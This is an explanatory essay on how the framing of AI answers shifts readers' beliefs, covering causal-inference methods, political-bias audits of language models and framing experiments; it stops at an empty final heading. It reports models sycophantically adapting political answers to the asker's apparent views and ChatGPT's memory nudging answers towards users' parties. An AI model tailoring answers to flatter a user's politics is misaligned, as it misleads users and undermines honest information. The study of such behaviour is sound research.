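# Measuring How the Framing of AI Answers Changes What Readers Believe

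## What an answer says and what its reader concludes

Framing is the choice of what a message emphasizes, what it omits, what it puts first and how it words its claims. It is separate from whether those claims are true. Journalists, doctors and advertisers all frame what they tell people, and so do AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now answer questions about medicine, politics and money. Framing is hard to avoid because any account has to start somewhere and leave something out. These AI systems run on language models, which are programs that a company trains on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to give useful answers. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness at each step, so two people who ask the same question can get answers that agree on the facts but emphasize different ones.

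Researchers study whether such differences change what people believe, and by how much. Their methods come mostly from experimental psychology and the statistics of medical trials.

### Two true answers about one drug

In a five-year trial of a fictitious Drug X, 1% of the people who took the drug had a stroke, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo (a dummy pill). Serious bleeding occurred in 2% of people on the drug and 1% of those on the placebo. The stroke figures come from an illustration in *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023), advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to companies on using numbers in advertisements. The bleeding figures are made up to match.

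Someone whose doctor has proposed Drug X asks an AI system about it. The system might produce this:

> Drug X halves the risk of stroke. In a five-year trial, 1% of people taking it had a stroke, compared with 2% of people taking a placebo. Serious bleeding was more common with the drug, at 2% compared with 1%.

Or it might produce this:

> Drug X doubles the risk of serious bleeding. In a five-year trial, 2% of people taking it had a serious bleed, compared with 1% of people taking a placebo. Strokes were less common with the drug, at 1% compared with 2%.

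Both answers are accurate and contain the same four percentages. They also follow the FDA's main advice to give figures for the comparison group and to put absolute percentages beside any relative figure, such as "halves". The agency worries about relative figures because consumers may find them harder to understand and more favourable than absolute ones. But each answer gives a relative figure for either the benefit or the harm, not both.

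After reading, one of the two readers might believe that the drug prevents strokes and has a side effect, and the other that it is a dangerous drug with some benefit. Or both might work out that, for every hundred people who take it, the drug prevents one stroke and causes one serious bleed, and reach the same conclusion. Which of these happens depends on how people interpret the answers, so it can't be determined by comparing the two texts alone.

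### Four things that go by the name of bias

When someone calls one of these answers biased, the complaint could be about any of four things.

It could be about whether the statements are true. A fact-checker can settle that by comparing each sentence with the trial, and both answers pass.

It could be about a property of the text, meaning anything that can be scored from the words alone. For example, strokes take up 27 of the 40 words in the benefit-first answer and 12 of the 41 in the harm-first answer. A text-only audit is a bias test that scores a model's output this way, without measuring its effect on readers. Auditors have far more refined scores than a word count, but those scores also depend only on the text.

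The complaint could also be a reader's opinion of the text. If researchers show people the harm-first answer and ask which side it favours, the replies measure its perceived slant. These replies are judgements about the answer, and readers may have formed them without changing any view about the drug. They are therefore not evidence of influence on their own, though they are easily mistaken for it because they come from human readers.

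Measuring the change in readers' beliefs requires asking them about the drug: how likely is it, from 0 to 100, that Drug X would do this patient more good than harm? The reader effect is the average difference in such beliefs caused by seeing one version of an answer instead of another.

An answer's effect on a reader's beliefs doesn't always match how slanted she thinks it is. A pharmacist who knows the trial well might find the harm-first answer badly slanted and not change her beliefs, while a patient who has never heard of the drug might find it perfectly fair and decide against treatment. The patient's case is, if anything, more troubling, because nobody in it has any reason to complain.

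AI companies draw part of this distinction. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, treats being truthful and being non-deceptive as separate requirements. Under the second, Claude must not try to create false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" and similar means. OpenAI likewise wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". Both rules are about what the model is trying to do, but the same model could give both answers about Drug X with no agenda and still leave their readers with different beliefs. Anthropic also points out that Claude talks with so many people that a nudge from it could affect society far more than the same nudge from one person.

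### Why the comparison has to be random

Suppose we could see what each of five people would believe after reading each answer. The numbers below are invented and use the 0 to 100 scale just described.

| Reader | After benefit-first answer | After harm-first answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| Omar | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Jean | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Pavel | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Iris | 30 | 35 | −5 |
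| Average | 56 | 47 | +9 |

Nobody can observe the last column of the table, because once Ruth has read one answer she can no longer be a person who has read only the other. Statisticians call the two possible results for each person potential outcomes. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (Rubin, 2008) defines a causal effect as a comparison of potential outcomes on a common set of units, here the same five readers. If $Y(1)$ is a reader's belief after the benefit-first answer and $Y(0)$ is the belief after the harm-first answer, the individual effect is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. We can observe only one of the two beliefs for each reader, so we can't calculate this effect, but we can hope to estimate the average effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, where $E$ stands for the average over all readers. In the table it is 9 points.

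The average change in opinion was positive, but only two of the five readers became more favourable to the drug. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, includes an exercise in which students construct such a case, where the average effect is positive although fewer than half of the people benefit.

Asking people whether an answer changed their minds is an unreliable way to measure its influence. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, explain that people often use the question to report their current opinion rather than how much it has changed. Pavel thinks fairly well of the drug whatever he reads. If a researcher asks whether the answer made him more favourable, he may well say yes, meaning only that he is in favour. Questioning each person before and after reading is better, but the first question may itself make someone think about strokes and bleeding,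 and without a comparison group the researcher cannot separate that effect from the influence of the answer.

Another shortcut is to compare people who have already read one answer or the other, but this can mislead because people don't come across answers at random. Someone who asks "Is Drug X dangerous?" will probably get something like the harm-first answer, and someone who asks how the drug helps will probably get something like the benefit-first one. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Pavel, who lean towards the drug, read the benefit-first answer, and Jean and Iris read the harm-first one. The first group averages 70 and the second 37.5, a gap of 32.5 points, while the true average effect is 9. If all five had read the harm-first answer, the first group would still have averaged 53 and the second 37.5, so about half of the gap comes from differences between the readers.

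Statisticians call this selection bias, and it can produce a gap even when there is no effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), another textbook, describes a hypothetical world in which marijuana has no effect on how long people live. Marijuana smokers in that world still die younger because they also drink more.

The cure is random assignment: a coin, or a computer doing the same job, decides who reads which answer. The idea is old. The textbook quotes the physician Jan Baptist van Helmont, who proposed to "cast lots" over patients so that he could treat one half without bloodletting, his rivals could treat the other half their own way, and everyone could count the funerals. A coin knows nothing about Ruth's optimism or Iris's fear of bleeding, so neither can influence which answer they get. In the notation above, if $D$ is 1 for readers of the benefit-first answer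 and 0 for the rest, random assignment makes $D$ independent of $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$, and then

$$E[Y \mid D=1] - E[Y \mid D=0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

The left side is the observed difference between two groups, and the right side is the average effect, which nobody can observe directly. Rubin stresses that randomization balances the groups, in expectation, on every prior characteristic, whether or not the researcher has measured it. This is its advantage over statistical adjustment, which can correct only for recorded characteristics. With five readers, coin flips could still easily put all the optimists in one group, but with several hundred, a large imbalance is unlikely.

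Two further conditions must hold. First, everyone in a group must receive the same treatment. A language model that writes a new answer for each participant breaks this condition, because the answers differ slightly. The experimenter can either fix the two texts in advance or accept that the result describes an average over many texts. Second, each reader's belief must depend only on the answer that reader saw. A couple assigned to different groups would break this condition if they discussed what they had read.

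Experimenters also have to choose a control group, meaning participants who do not get the treatment under study. If the control group reads the harm-first answer, the experiment measures the difference between the two answers' effects, but not the effect of each answer on its own. A 9-point gap could come entirely from the benefit-first answer raising beliefs or entirely from the harm-first answer lowering them. Adding a third group that reads no answer would let experimenters distinguish these cases.

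### Reading the result of an experiment

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 400 people, 200 to each answer, and the averages are again 56 and 47. Whether a 9-point difference is large depends partly on how much people differ within each group. Researchers usually judge this with Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual responses spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 22.5 points, d is 9 divided by 22.5, or 0.4.

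The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, and these labels are widely used. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that they are arbitrary and gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with a d of only 0.1. Typical effect sizes also differ between fields. For social psychology, *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 as small, medium and large, so 0.4 would be slightly above medium there but below medium on Cohen's scale. If responses follow a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.4 means that a random reader of the benefit-first answer rates the drug higher than a random reader of the harm-first answer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

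The 9 points are also only an estimate, since a study of another 400 people would give a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, here about 4.6 to 13.4 points. With 1,600 readers, it would narrow to about 6.8 to 11.2. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% describes the method. If researchers computed such intervals over very many studies, and all the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This does not mean that this particular range has a 95% chance of containing it. A repeat of the same size would produce an estimate inside the first interval only about 83% of the time.

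Researchers call a result statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. With 40,000 readers, a difference of half a point on the 100-point scale would usually qualify, but a difference that small is unlikely to matter to any patient. The size of the effect and the width of the interval are therefore more informative than whether the result is significant.

Our experimenter could ask whether the drug does more good than harm, whether the reader would take it, and whether the reader would recommend it to a parent, then write up whichever question gave the most striking result. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers record key decisions before they collect or analyse the data, including which question counts, how many people to recruit, and whose responses to exclude. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025)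 recommends preregistration where feasible, but notes that it cannot fix a flawed analysis and that the registered plan may be an arbitrary choice among several reasonable ones.

### Can the text stand in for the reader?

Experiments on readers are slow and expensive. Comparing one pair of answers about one drug takes hundreds of people, whereas a computer can score the text of thousands of answers in an afternoon. If those scores reliably predicted what readers would come to believe, there would be little reason to run the experiments. The central question about bias audits of AI answers is whether inspecting the text can replace measuring what readers believe.

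Advertising law has long dealt with the gap between what a text says and what its readers conclude. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would judge an advertisement by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable consumer. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because people may glance only at the headline. The commission often determines the impression by reading the advertisement itself. For instance, it objected to a Listerine label that placed a line about killing germs directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, which together conveyed that the mouthwash could cure colds. In other cases the FTC wants outside evidence, such as surveys or tests in which consumers report what they took from the advertisement. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown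 that shoppers assumed Alaskans had made them, and the commission could not infer this from the goods alone.

The commission relies on the text where the implied meaning is plain and on evidence from consumers where it is not. That seems sensible for advertisements, but Drug X is a harder case. The commission is looking for a false impression, and neither "this drug prevents strokes" nor "this drug causes bleeding" is false. Two true answers may still lead similar people to different conclusions, and even a careful reading of one answer would not show this.

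A text score could replace measuring readers' beliefs only if it were high for pairs of answers that lead readers to different conclusions and low for pairs that don't. It could miss a difference in wording that greatly changes what readers believe, or flag one that has no effect. Checking for these errors requires both scoring the text and measuring readers' beliefs for the same answers.

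## What bias audits of the text measure

Counting the words about strokes in each Drug X answer is a very simple text-only audit. Researchers and AI companies run far more elaborate ones, mostly about politics. An auditor has to choose which prompts to send to the model, how to score the answers, and what score an unbiased model would get. The results depend heavily on these choices. In one recent audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored clearly left of centre, while in another, ChatGPT, running the same model, mentioned the radical right more often than any other political family.

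### Political questionnaires

Some audits give the model a test written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements, and the respondent strongly agrees, agrees, disagrees or strongly disagrees with each. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) scores these replies +2, +1, −1 and −2, and flips the sign wherever agreement is the left-wing answer. The average is the model's position, from −2 (left) to +2 (right). *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) places 26 models on a map with one axis for economic questions and another for social ones.

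The score depends partly on the mix of statements. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements for which agreeing is the right-wing answer, 20 for which it is the left-wing answer, and six that are not political. A model that agreed with every statement would therefore score (36 − 20)/62, or about 0.26 points to the right.

Other questionnaires come with a record of how real people answered. The Pew Research Center regularly surveys a large panel of Americans, and Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether models' replies to 1,540 of its questions were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far answers must move, on average, to turn one set into another. Suppose a question has four options, from strong support to strong opposition, and the model picks strong support. Democrats split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across the options, in that order, and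 Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. To match the model, 30% of Democrats would have to move one step, 15% two steps and 5% three steps, an average of 0.75 steps per person. Republicans would have to move an average of 2 steps, so the model is closer to the Democrats. Dividing by the maximum of 3 steps puts both distances on a scale from 0 to 1, here 0.25 and 0.67.

All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left on both measures. Their Compass scores ran from −1.23 to −0.42, and they were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the Pew questions.

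These scores describe which option a model picks when it has to pick one. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado objects to forcing a system to choose from fixed replies and adds that the tests have their own calibration biases. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticizes an early study in which ChatGPT never declined to give an opinion, and attributes the lack of refusals to a prompt far more constrained than anything in real use.

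Forcing a model to choose can produce lopsided results. The design studio Convovo told Grok and OpenAI's GPT to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Users also rarely ask such questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for make up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude.

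### Answers that depend on who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a questionnaire score is a fixed property of the model. In April 2026 they put 1,643 questions from three questionnaires (the Compass, the Pew panel and Pew's Political Typology quiz) to six models from five companies. They then repeated 587 of the questions under six conditions, changing only what came before the question. In one condition the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They collected 30,990 responses in total.

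The middle column of the table gives the range across the six models on the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans. The last column comes from a follow-up on 30 of those questions, in which the researchers asked each model which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| How the asker is introduced | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats | Model reports that the asker wants the Democratic answer |
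|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction moved every model from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican answers, while the progressive one changed the answers much less. Törnberg and Schimmel call this sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adapt their answers to the user's apparent views. They argue that sycophancy affects the ordinary audit too. The models reported that the asker wanted the Democratic answer even when there was no introduction. When asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI barely changed the answers.

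The score clearly seems to depend on the asker, since all six models moved in the same direction and repeated runs gave similar results. The evidence is weaker that models lean left in audits *because* they take the auditor for a left-leaning academic. Törnberg and Schimmel also tried introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. On the 30 most divisive questions, none of these introductions changed the models' distance from Democrats by more than 0.035, compared with 0.47 when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican. So the default score may be a fair guide to what a user with no obvious politics would get. The models may also have read the conservative introduction as a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift.

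They also report that the models that started furthest left moved right the most (a correlation of 0.80), which they take as a sign of adaptation. But a model that starts further left has more room to move right, and six models are very few for a correlation.

### Grading what the model writes

Most people want an explanation from a chatbot rather than a multiple-choice answer, so other auditors let the model write freely. They then score the answer's stance, meaning the side it favours, or its tone. They can also compare the tone of a summary with that of the original text.

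OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an audit with about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades each answer for five faults:

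- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting others
- refusing to answer without good reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The scores are based on OpenAI's own rubric, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that 10% of answers are biased. Even the reference answers that the company created to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. The score is most useful for comparing models or prompts. For example, the models scored worst on charged liberal questions.

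OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's sample, 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, OpenAI's estimate would mean that at most about 0.17% of those show signs of bias, which is still low. But the evaluation leaves out answers that rely on web search, which people following an election are likely to need.

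The fault of covering only one side is the closest to the problem with Drug X. But a grader might still pass both Drug X answers, because each reports strokes and bleeding with the same percentages.

### Comparing answers to opposite requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to paired prompts, so it doesn't have to define what a neutral answer looks like. It uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low mark for even-handedness.

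Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was claiming 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. The site tested two of those models on 36 pairs of its own, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. Scores this close to the maximum also make it hard to tell good models apart.

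A paired-prompt audit checks whether a model treats two opposing requests equally, but a user normally sees only one of the two answers. Suppose one person asks for the case for Drug X and another asks for the case against it. A model that gives the first person a benefit-first answer and the second a harm-first answer has treated both requests equally, so it passes the audit. The two people may still end up with opposite beliefs about the drug.

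A model can score high for even-handedness and still give many one-sided answers. In Anthropic's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its answers acknowledged opposing views, which Anthropic measured separately. The low figure is not necessarily a fault, because many of the prompts ask for one-sided writing.

Both companies use automated graders because having people read so many answers would cost too much. When Anthropic checked its grader against others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement is easier to reach when nearly all pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

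The graders also disagreed more about some models than others. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the largest gap, over Llama 4, to a difference in how the graders applied the criterion. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had requested. Better instructions could fix that, but agreement between graders still would not be evidence about readers, because two graders can apply a rubric identically and the rubric may still reward features that influence no one.

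### Counting parties, topics and sources

Counting the parties and politicians an answer mentions takes less judgement than grading the answer for bias. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used automated browsers to send neutral questions, such as "Who should I vote for", to four search engines and two chatbots before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They sorted every party, politician and ideology in the results into political families. In the European results, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right most. For the US, they also counted issues. Microsoft's Copilot leaned slightly towards issues that matter much more to Democrats, but the lean was not statistically significant. ChatGPT 's answers included issues that matter more to one party's voters more frequently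 than Copilot's did. The chatbot results are based on only 205 answers, compared with about 4,360 pages of search results.

Deciding how many mentions a party should get is difficult. If one of five political families gets 25% of the mentions, it has more than an equal share, but less than its voters might expect if it polls at 30%. Damião and colleagues compared their counts with an equal split, past election results, polls and news coverage, each of which implies a different idea of neutrality.

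A count of mentions also doesn't distinguish between recommending a party and warning against it, which is how ChatGPT can favour left-wing options in a questionnaire and still mention the radical right most. Counts of sources have the same problem. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) tallied what five models searched for, read and cited on the 2026 Senate races, but two answers can cite the same newspaper article and take different facts from it.

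### ChatGPT with its memory on

All of these audits send prompts from a blank account or through a developer interface, but real users often have a chat history. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a person's earlier conversations, so someone who once mentioned a job or a church may get a different answer about an election. Answers also change over time, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that researchers usually can't recover the answers a chatbot was giving last month.

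*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit of ChatGPT through the real accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the four days before the November midterms. Each account sent the same questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of whether it had used memory.

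The repeats are needed because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. In a made-up example, two answers with memory off differ by 0.6 points on average, and an answer with memory on differs from one with memory off by 0.7. Only the extra 0.1 is due to memory. The actual result was also about 0.1 points, or 0.12 standard deviations. With memory on, the answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

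The slant rarely took the form of open advice. The judges found that just 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate, in contrast to Convovo's forced choices. The researchers think the difference lies mainly in what the answers emphasize, since they found no substantial change in tone or sources. Structure changed slightly. For example, answers with memory on cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026).

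These figures are preliminary, and the shift is small. But an audit from a blank account would miss it, and so would an average over all users if Democrats and Republicans were equally common, because the two groups' shifts would cancel out. The standard deviations describe how much the answers vary, so they are not comparable to the Cohen's d of 0.4 for beliefs about Drug X. Nobody measured whether the participants' views of the candidates changed.

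### When people do the rating

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked Americans to compare pairs of answers for partisan slant, without the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, an average of 18 each.

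*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

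This improves on questionnaires in one respect, because people judged the kind of answer that users read. It also ranks models differently from Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, in which the two models with the most left-wing Compass scores, out of six, came from Google and DeepSeek. The two studies used different sets of models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a model could easily pick left-wing options on a test and still write explanations that people find balanced.

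Perceived slant is a reader's opinion about the text. One question was whether the US should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and people rated its answer as left-leaning. The researchers did not measure how the answer affected anyone's view of the death penalty. A supporter of the death penalty could recognize the slant and become more determined to keep it.

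The head-to-head comparison also makes omissions easier to notice than they are in ordinary use. A person who sees two answers side by side can notice that one leaves out deterrence, but a user who gets only that answer has to know the debate already. On an unfamiliar subject like Drug X, hardly anyone might notice the most consequential omission.

Ratings of slant also don't show whether an answer is accurate. Hall acknowledges that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted.

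Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. This may be an improvement, but people may also be more willing to believe a source they trust, so the same instruction could make an answer seem less slanted and increase its effect on what readers believe.

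## Framing experiments in communication science

Psychologists and communication researchers tested whether wording changes opinions long before people asked chatbots political questions. They mostly used short puzzles, news stories and political arguments. Unlike the audits described so far, their experiments measured what people thought or chose after reading.

### Equivalence and emphasis

Equivalence framing describes logically identical information in different words, as when a surgeon tells a patient either that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Emphasis framing stresses different true considerations about the same subject. For example, a journalist can write about a new road as relief for commuters or as the loss of a wood. The reference entry *Framing Theory* describes emphasis framing as closer to real journalism, since reporters constantly decide what to write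 about but seldom choose between logically identical sentences.

The two Drug X answers fit both definitions. They are logically equivalent, because a reader could work out "halves" and "doubles" from the percentages in either answer, and they stress different considerations. An answer that left out bleeding would be emphasis framing only.

People often confuse framing with related effects. In agenda setting, the amount of coverage an issue gets changes how important people think it is. A month of front pages about crime might convince readers that crime is the country's biggest problem without changing their views on what to do about it. Priming affects how people judge something else. After that month, voters might rate the president mainly on crime. New information changes what people think the facts are, as when a patient learns for the first time that Drug X can cause bleeding.

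A simple model from psychology shows how framing differs from new information. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

$$A = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how strongly a person thinks consideration $i$ counts for or against something, and $w_i$ is the weight they give it. Suppose a patient scores stroke prevention at +50 and bleeding at −50. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, her attitude to the drug is +10. If the weights swap, it is −10, so she now opposes the drug even though she believes the same facts as before. In this model, new information changes the $v$ terms or adds a new one, and framing changes the $w$ terms.

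### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of equivalence framing is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine that the US was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Another 155 people got the same choice, but with the outcomes described as deaths.

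| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78%) |

The programmes are the same in both rows, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Yet the share of participants who chose the certain programme fell from 72% to 22%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently had they read the other wording. By a common conversion, the drop is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 1.2, three times the 0.4 in the Drug X example.

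In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life gained or lost adds less than the one before. Suppose the felt value of saving lives is the square root of their number, and deaths count the same way but as negatives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths has a value of −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

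Another account, query theory, attributes framing effects to attention and memory. Composto, Duncan and colleagues examine it in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*. According to the theory, people first search their memory for reasons on one side, which makes reasons on the other side harder to recall. If this is right, a patient who reads about strokes first may think of several reasons to take Drug X before she reads about the bleeding.

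Critics of the disease problem question whether the two wordings are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. A speaker who talks about lives saved may also seem to be recommending the programme. Both are reasonable inferences in conversation, even though the logic of the problem doesn't support them.

The disease problem also measures a choice, not a belief. The two groups could have agreed about how many people would probably die under each programme and still chosen differently. Its framing effect is also unusually strong. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described outcomes in either positive or negative terms, and found a moderate average effect.

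### A Ku Klux Klan rally

In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed each participant one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist organization. One story framed the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan.

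Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for framing effects. A news story might make a consideration *available* by introducing something viewers had never thought of, such as the cost of policing a rally. It might make a familiar consideration more *accessible*, so that it comes to mind more quickly. Or it might persuade viewers that a consideration is *applicable*, meaning relevant to the case and deserving of weight.

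Nelson and colleagues tested two of these explanations, accessibility and applicability. If the stories worked through accessibility, ideas about public order should have come to mind more easily for viewers of the public order story. Psychologists can check this by timing how fast people recognize related words. They found no such difference, but the stories did change how important people thought public order was. This favours applicability, because the two groups could think of disorder equally easily but one gave it more weight.

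The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the effect itself. The researchers randomized the stories but not how much importance people attached to public order. Someone who had already decided against the rally might justify that decision afterwards by saying that public order matters most.

Two television stories also differ in much more than their frame, including the footage and the people interviewed. A second experiment presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service and gave the same results, which makes it less likely that the original footage caused the difference.

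### When people hear both sides

Each person in the first rally experiment saw one frame, but in a real controversy people usually hear arguments from both sides. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), asking adults and college students for their opinions on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, so a strong argument heard once may outweigh a weak one heard several times.

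A problem with audits that count mentions is that they give two weak arguments twice the score of one compelling argument. An auditor could try to weight arguments by strength, but a strong argument is one that people find convincing, and researchers usually identify those by asking people.

The effect of competing messages also depends on their timing. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which people received competing messages in different sequences. Opposing messages can cancel out when people get them together. When days or weeks separate them, the earlier arguments become less accessible and most people give more weight to the latest message. Summarizing this work, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) point out that the pattern depends on how people process what they read, and that most framing research looks at a single point in time.

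An experiment that asks for opinions straight after the text therefore probably measures the effect near its peak. That may be the right time to measure when readers act on an AI answer immediately, as they might in a pharmacy queue, but not when they act weeks later, such as by reading an answer in September and voting in November.

### How large the effects are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 138 experiments on political framing. On average, framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions. If "medium" means a Cohen's d of 0.5, a random person who saw the more favourable frame would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who saw the other frame about 64% of the time.

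The effects on behaviour were negligible, and effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames. An article can make someone slightly more favourable towards a policy without changing their vote, which also depends on party loyalty, habit and everything else they have heard. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but only within limits. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in their review of framing research, and add that people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

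Even these averages may be too high, because journals have tended to publish striking results and reject null ones. The averages also cover many kinds of text, so they don't reliably predict the effect for any one pair of answers. Both Drug X answers mention strokes and bleeding, which makes them similar to the experiments with competing frames, so the safer guess is that the difference between them has a small effect.

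### Headlines on accurate articles

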